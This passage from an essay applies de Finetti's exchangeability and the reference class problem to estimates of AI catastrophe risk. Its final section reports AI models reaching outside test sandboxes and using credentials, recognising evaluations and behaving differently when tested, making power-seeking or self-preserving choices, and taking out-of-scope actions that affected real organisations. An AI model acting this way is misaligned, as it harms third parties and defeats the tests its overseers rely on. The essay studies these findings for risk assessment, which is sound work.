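This works well because someone could test the man, and it is clear what the test would be. It is less clear what would count as a second launch of the probe. If Ben imagines an exact copy with the same software in the same weather, he will expect it to have the same outcome as the first, and his answers will be close to Carl's. If he imagines a probe that another team has built and put on another rocket, he may learn very little about the second launch from the first, and he will answer more like Ana. His credence that the actual launch will fail is 0.1 in both cases, but he gets a different μ each time because he has imagined a different second launch. His μ therefore depends on his credences about imagined events.

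It is also hard to hold Ben to those credences. Suppose he prices tickets on the second launch, and everyone gets their money back if it never takes place. He could charge 90p for a £1 ticket on failure and pay 90p for a £1 ticket on success, or name any other prices, and he would never lose money. Berkovitz thinks this is why de Finetti insisted on verifiable events. Nobody ever settles a bet on any other kind, so the betting argument can't distinguish coherent credences about them from incoherent ones. In a passage Suppes quotes from "La prévision", de Finetti applied the same standard to every concept, saying that a notion is "only a word without meaning" until people know how to verify some statement that uses it.

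Berkovitz reads a conditional credence as a statement of the form "if I come to know that the first launch failed, my credence in a second failure will be 0.18". If Ben never learns that the first launch failed, the statement is neither true nor false. For such cases Berkovitz offers a counterfactual version, about what Ben's credence would have been if he had learned of a failure. That version can be true, but it describes Ben's state of mind in circumstances that never arise, and he may not have a settled opinion about a launch he has barely described.

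Berkovitz also points out that de Finetti was pragmatic about verification and accepted some highly theoretical or idealized forms of it. If the agency has the parts for a second probe and only lacks the money, it would be pedantic to deny that Ben has credences about launching it. When someone could describe imagined trials in detail and somebody could carry them out, they are a reasonable guide to what she thinks. The vaguer the description gets, the more freely she can choose μ by choosing what to imagine.

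### Choosing a class

The engineers might instead look at real past launches. If Ana judged her launch exchangeable with a long series of earlier ones, the theorem would apply, and she could learn from their record. But she has several series to choose from. Suppose the probe's launch is the maiden flight of a new rocket and also one of the agency's launches, and that 8 of the last 20 such maiden flights failed, but only 3 of the agency's last 60 launches did. With a uniform μ, the rule of succession gives a probability of failure of 9/22, or 0.41, based on the maiden flights, and 4/62, or 0.06, based on the agency's launches.

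Each series has its own as-if chance, so "the unknown chance that this launch will fail" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a series. Ana could treat the two kinds of launch as similar but distinguishable, like the bent coin and the lopsided one. She would then have to decide how similar they are to each other and to the launch she cares about, and neither record contains the answer.

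Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of events whose record someone uses to estimate the probability of one event. The logician John Venn saw in the nineteenth century that every individual belongs to indefinitely many classes. Hans Reichenbach, a frequency theorist, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but there may be no single narrowest class. An actuary might have death rates for fifty-year-old carpenters and for fifty-year-olds in Mr A's town, but none for fifty-year-old carpenters in that town. If the two rates are 2 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the rate among the few people in both groups could be almost anything.

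Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects every view of probability, not just the frequency view, which identifies the probability with the frequency in some class. On the propensity view, for instance, one has to say which features of a set-up count as part of it, and different choices give different tendencies to fail.

A subjectivist who requires only coherence seems to escape the reference class problem, because she can have a credence of 0.1 without choosing a class. According to Hájek, she avoids the problem only by giving no guidance about what to believe. If she adds that credences should take account of known frequencies, as de Finetti certainly thought, she has to decide which frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also argues that replacing propensities with credences does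 not solve the problem, and that the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations ought to constrain a person's credences.

Hájek himself proposes treating conditional probability as basic. The probability that Mr A will die given that he is a carpenter and the probability that he will die given that he lives in a certain town are then different quantities, so they do not conflict. This clarifies what the numbers mean, but someone selling Mr A life insurance still needs to know which one to use.

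De Finetti also thought, as Berkovitz explains, that every probability is conditional on the information a person has at the time. This suggests that the insurer should use everything she knows about Mr A. That is good advice, but if she knows him at all well, her information probably fits nobody else, and the class has one member. She then has to get from the death rates of larger groups to a credence about Mr A by judging which differences matter. De Finetti would not have been troubled by this, but it means that any as-if chance a class gives a single event depends on the person who chose the class.

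The choice is easier for people who make many predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem across many cases, although they can't solve it for one individual. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 customers of Mr A's age. Half work in a dangerous trade, and 15 per cent of them will die over the next ten years. The other half work in a safe trade, and 5 per cent of them will die. If the insurer groups its customers by age alone, it gives each of them a 10 per cent probability of dying, and its average Brier penalty is 0.09. If it also groups them by trade, the average penalty falls to 0.0875. Over 100,000 customers, the difference adds up to 250, which is far too large to be luck, so the insurer can learn that trade is worth recording.

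Now suppose the insurer had only Mr A, who works in the dangerous trade. If he dies, the penalty is 0.72 with the finer grouping and 0.81 with the coarser one. If he lives, the penalties are about 0.02 and 0.01 respectively. Judging by others in his trade, he has an 85 per cent probability of living, so the coarser grouping will probably get the lower penalty even though it is the worse one.

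## Is AI catastrophe one of a series of similar past events?

An insurer with 100,000 customers can test which way of grouping them best predicts their claims. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe, so anyone who wants to learn about it from past events has to judge whether AI belongs with them. To use de Finetti's theorem, she has to judge whether swapping the outcomes of any two of the events, AI included, would leave her probability for the whole sequence of outcomes unchanged.

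### The swap test

Suppose Nora, a policy analyst, wants to treat AI as the eleventh in a series of technologies that transformed human life, one of which is nuclear fission. She should compare two possibilities: that AI causes a catastrophe and fission doesn't, and that fission causes one and AI doesn't. If the series is exchangeable for her, she finds them equally credible, whatever she supposes about the other nine technologies. She can then repeat the test with each of the nine in place of fission. If the series passes every test, it is exchangeable for her, because any rearrangement can be produced by repeatedly swapping AI with another technology.

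Nora already knows that fission has not ended humanity so far, so she has to ask what she would think if she knew what each technology was but not how it had turned out.

She also needs to ask whether she would let the record of the other technologies change her credence. Passing the swap test doesn't guarantee this, since someone with all her weight on θ = 0.01 would pass it and learn nothing. Nora can check by imagining a worse record. With a uniform mixing distribution μ, no catastrophes in ten technologies would give her a credence of 1/12 in an AI catastrophe, but three would give her 4/12. Someone who finds the clean record reassuring, but would have dismissed a bad one on the grounds that AI is different, is not treating the series as exchangeable.

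*The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1981) describes statistical inference as reasoning from a sample to a new individual, and exchangeability as one way to justify that step. Here the new individual is AI, and people have proposed several very different samples to compare it with.

### A collection of reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff gathered reference classes for the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than people at almost everything. For each class he looked for a frequency, such as how often a new species drives others to extinction. He made separate estimates for the first ten years, the first fifty years, and the whole lifetime of an invention or species. The table gives his main fifty-year figures for human extinction.

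| Reference class | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a cleverer or newly capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known threats of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in products | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

He gave the species the most weight because most arguments that AI is dangerous are about intelligence in general, so he thinks they should also hold for intelligent animals. He gave the known extinction threats the next highest weight, and everything else far less. With these weights, the arithmetic mean over all his classes is 3.75 per cent and the geometric mean is 0.03 per cent. His overall range for the probability of extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

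The two means differ so much because the arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest estimates. Estimates of 10 per cent and 0.001 per cent have an arithmetic mean of about 5 per cent, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 0.1 per cent. If the weights were Nora's credences about which class AI belongs to, she would have to use the arithmetic mean to be coherent. But no observation could settle which class AI really belongs to, so by de Finetti's standard the weights aren't credences. The rules of probability therefore don't determine how to combine the classes, and the choice of mean alone changes the answer by a factor of more than a hundred.

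Freitas-Groff also estimated that AI would come to control 5 to 60 per cent of humanity's resources. This is relevant because AI catastrophe includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction. However, many of the figures behind that range are shares, such as the half of the world's land that people use or US government spending as a share of GDP, and a share of 50 per cent is not a credence of 0.5 that something will happen.

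He calls the exercise rough and expects people to adjust his numbers. Critics complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. He answers that a collection of classes at least shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. That seems right, but it means the individual classes matter more than the average.

### Mammoths and apes

The table's 67 per cent is the share of genera of large animals that died out shortly after humans arrived. The share of species is half. Freitas-Groff notes that humans are one of eight species of great ape, and that the other seven have caused no extinctions that he knows of. Dividing a half by eight gives 6.25 per cent for each species of ape. Humans are also one of about 450 species of primate, and dividing by 450 instead gives 0.11 per cent.

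These calculations all use the same extinctions, but they differ because it isn't clear what counts as a trial. Nora could count every large animal that met humans, which would give her a long record, but all those animals met the same newcomer. A thousand tosses of a bent coin are excellent evidence about that coin but poor evidence about a coin of another shape. If she counts newcomers instead, the record contains only one disaster, and the number of trials depends on which animals she considers clever enough to include. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them.

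The two cases pass the swap test only if Nora finds "mammoths survive humans, but humans don't survive AI" as credible as "mammoths don't survive humans, but humans survive AI". Humans design and test AI and have a say in whether it arrives, whereas mammoths had no such control over humans. If she thinks this control makes people safer, the test fails and the mammoths' record overstates the risk from AI. The test also fails if she thinks AI could improve itself in ways that no animal could, but then the record understates the risk. Freitas-Groff mentions both possibilities and leans slightly towards thinking his figures are too low.

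He also considers the objection that hunting and disease killed the animals, whereas AI would presumably do something else. He answers that in both cases a newcomer uses what it wants without regard for its neighbours. Nora can accept that this description fits both cases and still not treat them as exchangeable.

### Accidents and other threats

No past disaster has caused human extinction. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, conclude that nobody can establish a relative frequency for it. People can still connect extinction with other events, such as volcanic eruptions or nuclear near misses, but judging the connection is partly subjective. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* distinguishes global catastrophes that would lead to extinction from those that would not.

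People often get around the problem by extrapolating from smaller disasters. Suppose Nora has a list of accidents that each killed at least ten people, and wants the probability that such an accident would kill all eight billion people. She assumes a power law, where the fraction of accidents that kill at least x people is (10/x)ᵃ for some number a. One accident in 28,000 kills everyone if a is 0.5, but only one in 800 million does if a is 1.

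She can't work out which value of a to use from a short record. Suppose her list has twenty accidents, none of which killed a thousand people. The probability of that is 12 per cent if a is 0.5 and 82 per cent if a is 1, so she can't confidently rule out either. The accidents may well be exchangeable for her, but her answer depends mainly on the shape of the curve where she has no data. Freitas-Groff uses a power-law estimate for bioterrorism, which gives a probability of about one in 90,000 that an attack would kill everyone. He tried something similar with incidents involving existing AI systems, but warned that the data were too sparse for it.

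One reason to treat AI differently from the accidents is that an AI system pursuing a goal might seek out the people it had missed, which an explosion can't do. Nora could therefore think that AI is no more likely than a chemical plant to kill a thousand people, but much more likely to kill everyone.

Freitas-Groff offers an argument about known extinction threats that comes close to a swap test. He would bet that many educated people who read chapters about asteroids and supervolcanoes, without further evidence or any social context, would judge those risks to be similar to the risk from AI. He may be right, but the threats are exchangeable for these readers only because they know so little about them. Once they learn how astronomers estimate the number of large asteroids, they have good reason to think an impact this century very improbable. None of that evidence is about AI, so the two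 threats are no longer exchangeable for them.

### Ten technologies or a thousand inventions

AI most obviously belongs in a series with other technologies. None of them has ended humanity, so with a uniform μ the rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next one will, where n is the number of past technologies counted. Nora's credence is 1/12, or 8.3 per cent, if she counts ten transforming technologies, and 1/1,002, or 0.1 per cent, if she counts a thousand inventions.

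The rule of succession applies even though people will only make a finite number of inventions. In *The Rule of Succession*, Zabell (1989) describes how the philosopher C. D. Broad derived it in 1918 for an urn with a fixed number of balls. Broad assumed that every possible number of black balls was equally probable, and got exactly the same answer as for an unending series, however many balls the urn held.

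The two answers differ because the trials are of different sizes. After n safe trials, the credence that the next k will also be safe is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). So after a thousand safe inventions, Nora's credence that at least one of the next hundred will cause a catastrophe is 100/1,101, or 9.1 per cent. If each of the ten great technologies consisted of about a hundred inventions, and AI does too, the long record and the short one give nearly the same figure. She gets a figure more than eighty times lower only if she counts AI as a single invention, and she can't tell from the record how many inventions AI amounts to.

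Few people would treat AI and the zip fastener as exchangeable, so it makes sense to compare AI with a narrower set of inventions. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. He used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives a probability of 1/(2n + 2) after n cases without a catastrophe, roughly half what the rule of succession gives. For the first ten years after an invention, he got 0.5 per cent by counting each invention separately and 4.5 per cent by grouping them into distinct categories. By his formula, those figures correspond to about 90 inventions and ten categories.

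When none of the past inventions caused a catastrophe, counting fewer of them as similar to AI raises the estimated probability that AI will. With a uniform μ, Nora gets 0.1 per cent from a thousand inventions, 1.1 per cent from 90 and 8.3 per cent from ten. If she decides that nothing in the past is similar enough to AI, n is zero and the rule gives 50 per cent, a number that comes entirely from the uniform distribution. Freitas-Groff says that his extinction figures for inventions depend heavily on the prior, and suggests treating them as an upper bound.

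### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares inventing things to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black one because "we have just been lucky", not because anyone was careful.

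If the draws are exchangeable for Nora, the record is evidence about the urn as well as a piece of luck. If 1 per cent of the balls were black, the probability of a thousand draws without a black one would be only about 1 in 23,000. However, the record need not count for much against there being a black ball somewhere. If the urn started with 10,000 balls and Nora considered every possible number of black ones equally credible, then after a thousand draws her credence that there are none would be 1,001/10,001. She would therefore be about 90 per cent confident that at least one remains.

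If Nora had initially put half her weight on an urn with no black balls and spread the other half evenly as before, her credence in a black ball after the same thousand draws would be about 0.09 per cent. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that his hypothesis is false. Whether Nora should agree depends almost entirely on how she distributed her weight before the first draw, and she can't learn from the urn how to distribute it.

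Bostrom also says the urn is too simple and suggests some changes. The balls might have textures that give clues to their colour. Strings might tie some of them together, so that drawing one drags out others. The urn is presumably long and narrow, because some technologies have to come before others.

Some of these changes may leave order irrelevant. If texture goes with colour, and Nora can feel the balls, she should treat each texture as a separate kind. A fixed order of drawing wouldn't matter if depth had nothing to do with colour, just as it doesn't matter if a shuffled pack is dealt from the top. But inventions have generally become more powerful over time, and many people think that the most dangerous ones are deepest in the urn. They consider a catastrophe more probable at the end of a series than at the beginning, so the draws aren't exchangeable for them, and a thousand white balls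 from the top of the urn are weak evidence about the colour of those at the bottom.

Recording only whether each ball was black also discards information that Nora might care about, because nuclear weapons and the zip fastener are both recorded as zeros. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. In 1954 physicists calculated that a new American bomb would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Bostrom remarks that we may have been lucky that the error was in the second calculation and not the first.

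### Kinds that nobody has seen before

Perhaps none of these series fits, because AI is a new kind of thing. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Zabell (1992) asks how anyone could have credences about kinds she has never thought of. An explorer in unfamiliar country might expect to see black crows and then come across a giant panda. She couldn't have had a credence about pandas beforehand, but she could have had one about whether the next animal would be of a new kind.

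In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for such cases, which Zabell explains with another urn. In its simplest version, the urn starts with only a black ball, called the mutator. Whenever someone draws the mutator, she puts it back with a ball of an entirely new colour. Whenever she draws a coloured ball, she puts it back with another of the same colour, as in Pólya's urn. After n draws there are n coloured balls. If each has a weight of 1 and the mutator has a weight of θ, the probability that the next draw produces a new kind is

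θ/(θ + n).

In this formula, θ is a constant that measures how readily new kinds appear. It isn't an as-if chance.

De Morgan's rule has its own form of exchangeability. With θ = 1, the explorer has credence 1/6 that only the first two of three animals will match, and the same credence for each of the other two pairs. She can judge these patterns without knowing what any of the animals are. The mathematician John Kingman proved a representation theorem for such patterns, and the rule follows from one natural choice of mixing distribution.

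With θ = 1, the probability that the next draw is of a new kind is 1/11 after ten draws and 1/1,001 after a thousand. These are probabilities of novelty, not of harm, though they are so close to 1/12 and 1/1,002 that someone might take them for estimates of the risk from an unprecedented technology. A new kind of thing can be beneficial, like penicillin, or harmful, like nerve gas. Drawing De Morgan's black ball only adds a colour to the urn, so its probability is not the probability of drawing Bostrom's black ball, which stands for a technology that ends civilization.

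To calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a new kind of technology, Nora would also need a credence that such a technology is catastrophic. If that credence were 1/100, she could multiply it by her 1/11 credence in a new kind and get 1/1,100, but the model doesn't supply the 1/100. If she considers AI a new kind, she doesn't need the 1/11, because people have already invented AI and she is uncertain only about what it will do.

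### Does AI belong to any class?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that extinction from AI has no reference class because it is "an event like no other". They add that this is a matter of degree and place events on a spectrum. A coin's past tosses are a very reliable guide to its future ones. For car accidents, the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20 per cent, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate, and extinction from AI is much harder still.

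Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of the risk from asteroids, even though no asteroid has ended humanity, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy. With AI, the unknowns are about technological progress and government rather than a physical system. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. In their view, none of these is evidence of whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

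Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, had already replied to this kind of argument. In 2015 it looked as if Greece might leave the euro, which no country had done. Tetlock said a Greek exit could still be classed as a failed negotiation, a country's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. He thought past cases were useful even for surprises like the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor quote him and answer that all such events are far less unusual than extinction from AI.

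Tetlock is right that an event with no precedent can fit several classes, but fitting a description is easier than passing the swap test. Someone can agree that a Greek exit would be a failed negotiation without being willing to swap it with a failed pay negotiation. His three classes could also have different failure rates, and a forecaster would have to decide how much weight to give each.

The record of past technologies is still some evidence about AI. Suppose that seven of the ten great technologies had each killed a billion people. Almost everyone would then be more worried about AI, presumably including Narayanan and Kapoor. Before a coherent person learns the record, her credence in an AI catastrophe is the average of the credences she would have after learning each possible record, weighted by how probable she thinks that record is. So if some records would raise her credence, others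 must lower it, and a clean record is the obvious candidate. The disagreement is about how much a clean record should lower it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about policy is stronger. They think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For de Finetti, exchangeability is a personal judgement, so a company that wants to release an AI model can refuse to treat AI as exchangeable with mammoths or nuclear fission without being incoherent.

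### How much similarity?

Partial exchangeability seems a sensible compromise. Nora can treat past inventions as exchangeable with each other and AI as a separate but related kind, like the lopsided coin. Bernardo explains that statisticians use partial exchangeability to combine information from related experiments in education, medicine and psychology. They use hierarchical models, in which each experiment has its own parameter and a further distribution describes how the parameters vary. A coherent analysis also needs a joint distribution over all the parameters, so somebody has to specify how they are related.

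Suppose Nora has credence s that AI is like past inventions, in the sense of sharing their as-if chance of catastrophe. Otherwise she thinks their record is irrelevant, and her credence in an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent for other reasons. With a uniform μ for the n past inventions, her overall credence is

s/(n + 2) + (1 − s) × 0.1.

| Credence that AI is like the others | After 10 safe technologies | After 1,000 safe inventions |
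|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 9.2% | 5.0% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The long record is reassuring only if she is almost certain that it applies to AI. After a thousand safe inventions, with s = 0.9, the one chance in ten that AI is different contributes 1 percentage point to her credence in catastrophe, and the record contributes only 0.09. A million more safe inventions would hardly change the total. They also would not make her more confident that AI resembles past inventions, because a run of safe inventions is equally probable whether or not it does.

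Statisticians have argued about similar judgements in more ordinary cases. In 1972 Oscar Kempthorne objected to using an exchangeable prior for schools, because the records showed that schools and their students differed widely. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) discusses his objection alongside later practice, in which pooling has become routine. In a simple hierarchical model, the estimate for each school moves towards the overall average, and it moves further when the schools' underlying effects vary less relative to the uncertainty in the estimates.

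This answers much of Kempthorne's objection, because data from several schools help to show how much the schools differ. In a well-known 1981 example, the statistician Donald Rubin had results from eight schools. But none of Nora's ten technologies has caused a catastrophe. That would be unsurprising whether they all had the same tiny chance of causing one or their chances differed a thousandfold, as long as the largest was small. Because the past outcomes don't vary, she can't use them to estimate how far a new technology might depart from the old ones.

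So she has to choose s herself, based on what she knows about how AI systems work and what people might do with them. After a thousand inventions, someone with s = 0.99 would have a credence of 0.2 per cent, and someone with s = 0.5 would have 5 per cent. They could both accept every fact about the inventions and every step of de Finetti's proof and still disagree. They would need evidence about AI itself to narrow the gap.

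## Can tests and incidents of AI systems supply the missing trials?

AI companies run each new model through thousands of tests before releasing it, which produces plenty of evidence about AI itself. These tests form long series with a recorded outcome for every trial, which the major technologies of the past lacked.

### One model, many runs

Many of the tests put an AI agent in a sandbox. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for instance by running commands and editing files, and a sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, a test of this kind from the AI company Anthropic. The agent gets a routine job in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something that would help it finish is left outside. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 kinds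 of weak sandbox, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), and the instructions never permit the agent to go outside.

Suppose someone draws scenarios at random from this pool and runs one model afresh on each. If Nora, the policy analyst, hears that the agent misused something outside in three of the first hundred runs, she has no reason to care which three. She therefore has much better grounds for treating the runs as exchangeable than she could have for ten technologies. The series is also extendible, at least roughly, because anyone can write more scenarios of the same sort.

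Figures Anthropic published in November 2026 show that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If the 3.1 per cent came from 1,700 runs, about 53 runs would have shown this behaviour. With a uniform mixing distribution μ, Nora's credence that the next run would show it too would be 54/1,702, or 3.2 per cent, and she could be 95 per cent confident that the as-if chance was between about 2.4 and 4 per cent.

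This as-if chance is the proportion of scenarios like these in which this model would use something from outside its sandbox. It is not the chance that the model will do so for a customer, because every scenario contains a temptation, which most customers' tasks presumably don't, and Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards it adds to its products. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates for the newest Claude models of 21 to 32 per cent for reaching outside and 0.6 to 1.6 per cent for misusing what they find there. The 3.1 per cent seems to fall in between because it counts any use of the material, authorized or not.

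Nora's estimate also depends on what she wants to predict. Each kind of sandbox has about 65 scenarios, so all 53 failures could have come from a single kind. If they did, she would still expect failures in about 3 per cent of further scenarios from the same pool. But for a 27th kind of sandbox, each of the 26 kinds would count as one trial, with one failure among them, and the rule of succession would give 2/28, or about 7 per cent.

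### A thousand clean runs

For the most serious kinds of failure, developers hope to see none at all. Suppose a model has completed 1,000 test runs without one. With a uniform μ, Nora's credence in a failure on the next run is 1/1,002, which sounds reassuring. But companies use their models far more than a thousand times, and her credence that the next million runs will also be clean is

1,001/1,001,001,

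or about 0.1 per cent. She is almost certain that there will be a failure somewhere in the million. To have credence 0.99 that the next million runs will be clean, she would need to have seen 99 million clean ones already.

The answer is very different if she starts with half her probability on a chance of exactly zero, as with the coin that might have two tails.

| Number of further runs | Credence that all are clean, uniform μ | Credence that all are clean, half the weight on zero |
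|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 99.95% |
| 10,000 | 9.1% | 99.91% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.90% |

Nora can't tell from a thousand clean runs which column to use. But she has reason to doubt that a language model's chance of failure is exactly zero. The model chooses its words partly at random, and it usually gives even very unlikely words some small probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that models asked the same question many times sometimes gave a harmful answer even when they nearly always refused. A chance of one in a trillion would be practically the same as zero over a million runs, so Nora can still put a lot of weight on very small values, but she needs more reason to do so than a thousand clean runs.

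A test record that looks clean may also contain undetected failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches only half of the failures, a thousand runs without an alarm provide about as much evidence as 500 runs known to be clean.

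### Forecasting the worst query

The rule of succession uses only the fact that all the runs were clean. Jones and colleagues get more information from the runs by measuring how close each one came to failing. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a single output from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. They estimate it by sampling many outputs or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. These probabilities differ from query to query even when every recorded output is harmless.

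Imagine that only one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and only one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Looking at ten times as many queries has cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase cuts it by the same proportion, first to 2.67 and then to 1.78. The worst query in 100,000 would therefore produce the behaviour about one time in 60. In general, if Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds,

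−log Q(n) = K n⁻ᶜ,

where K and c are constants. The form of this equation comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, and Jones and colleagues fit the constants to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, although a forecast of 1 per cent would count as a success if the true value were anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Across all their settings, they underestimated the risk from the worst query 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast how often a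 model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions, with an average error of 0.05. But the model chose these actions in multiple-choice questions about invented situations, and it might act differently in real ones.

The total risk from many queries can also be large even when the risk from each one is small. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 probability of eliciting a bad output, the probability of at least one is 63 per cent.

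The method doesn't need a uniform μ, but it assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. In de Finetti's terms, anyone who uses it judges them exchangeable. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ, and warn that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their queries to it.

### Models that suspect a test

Nora can apply the swap test to a test run and a real one. A car's brakes would probably pass, since they work the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so its runs could fail the swap test.

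AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases in its testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Suppose the same was true of Nora's 1,000 clean runs. Only 40 of them would then show how the model behaves when it doesn't consider that it might be in such a test. If she thinks only those 40 are exchangeable with real use, her credence in a failure on the next real run is 1/42, or 2.4 per cent, instead of 0.1 per cent.

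She may not be able to pick out the 40. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Researchers can instead look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) showed that simple statistical classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using only the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.3. The classifiers also recognised existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that these tests already look artificial to the model.

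A model may behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model might appear harmless in tests and act differently once in use. But a model that behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real could have a higher failure rate in tests than in use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in one AISI test with real internet access, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation.

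Järviniemi and colleagues don't think this excuses the model. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, but Nora still can't tell how far to adjust a test rate, or even in which direction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes a similar complaint about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for that model, but said little about how this changed the model's behaviour.

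Nora could treat tests and real use as partially exchangeable, with separate as-if chances and some link between them. To learn about the link, she would need records of both tests and real use. Real use does leave a record. Anthropic, for example, found one kind of unwanted action in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model outputs it monitored. But most of that record arrives after the company has released the model, too late to inform the decision to release it.

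### The next model

Even a perfect record of one model is only indirect evidence about its successor. On Siren, the rate of unauthorized use was 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5, 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and below 2 per cent for the newest models. In the other pair of figures, the rate was 39 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. If Nora pooled equal numbers of those runs from each model, she would get about 21 per cent, far from either model's rate.

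Order matters in this series because developers try to correct the faults they find. Anyone who expects them to succeed should consider "the old model fails and the new one doesn't" more likely than the reverse. Whether the trend supports predicting an even lower rate for the next model depends on why the rate fell. 杨 reports that Anthropic isn't sure why, though its researchers think that training models to respect boundaries may have helped. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are more aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the improvement is due to test awareness, it might not extend to real use.

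Some arguments treat each model as a single trial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in its current ones. A model is misaligned if it has tendencies its developers did not intend. If none of ten earlier models was severely misaligned, a uniform μ would give a credence of 1/12 that the next one is. The number of runs each model had completed would not change this figure. Nora also has to be sure that none of the earlier models was severely misaligned, which is difficult if tests might miss the fault. One limitation the report lists is that models' abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

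### How many trials was that?

Incidents outside the test scenarios are even harder to count. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for cases where its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes its finding of three incidents involving six runs, with four of the runs affecting the same organisation. Nora could count either the three incidents or the six runs as failures.

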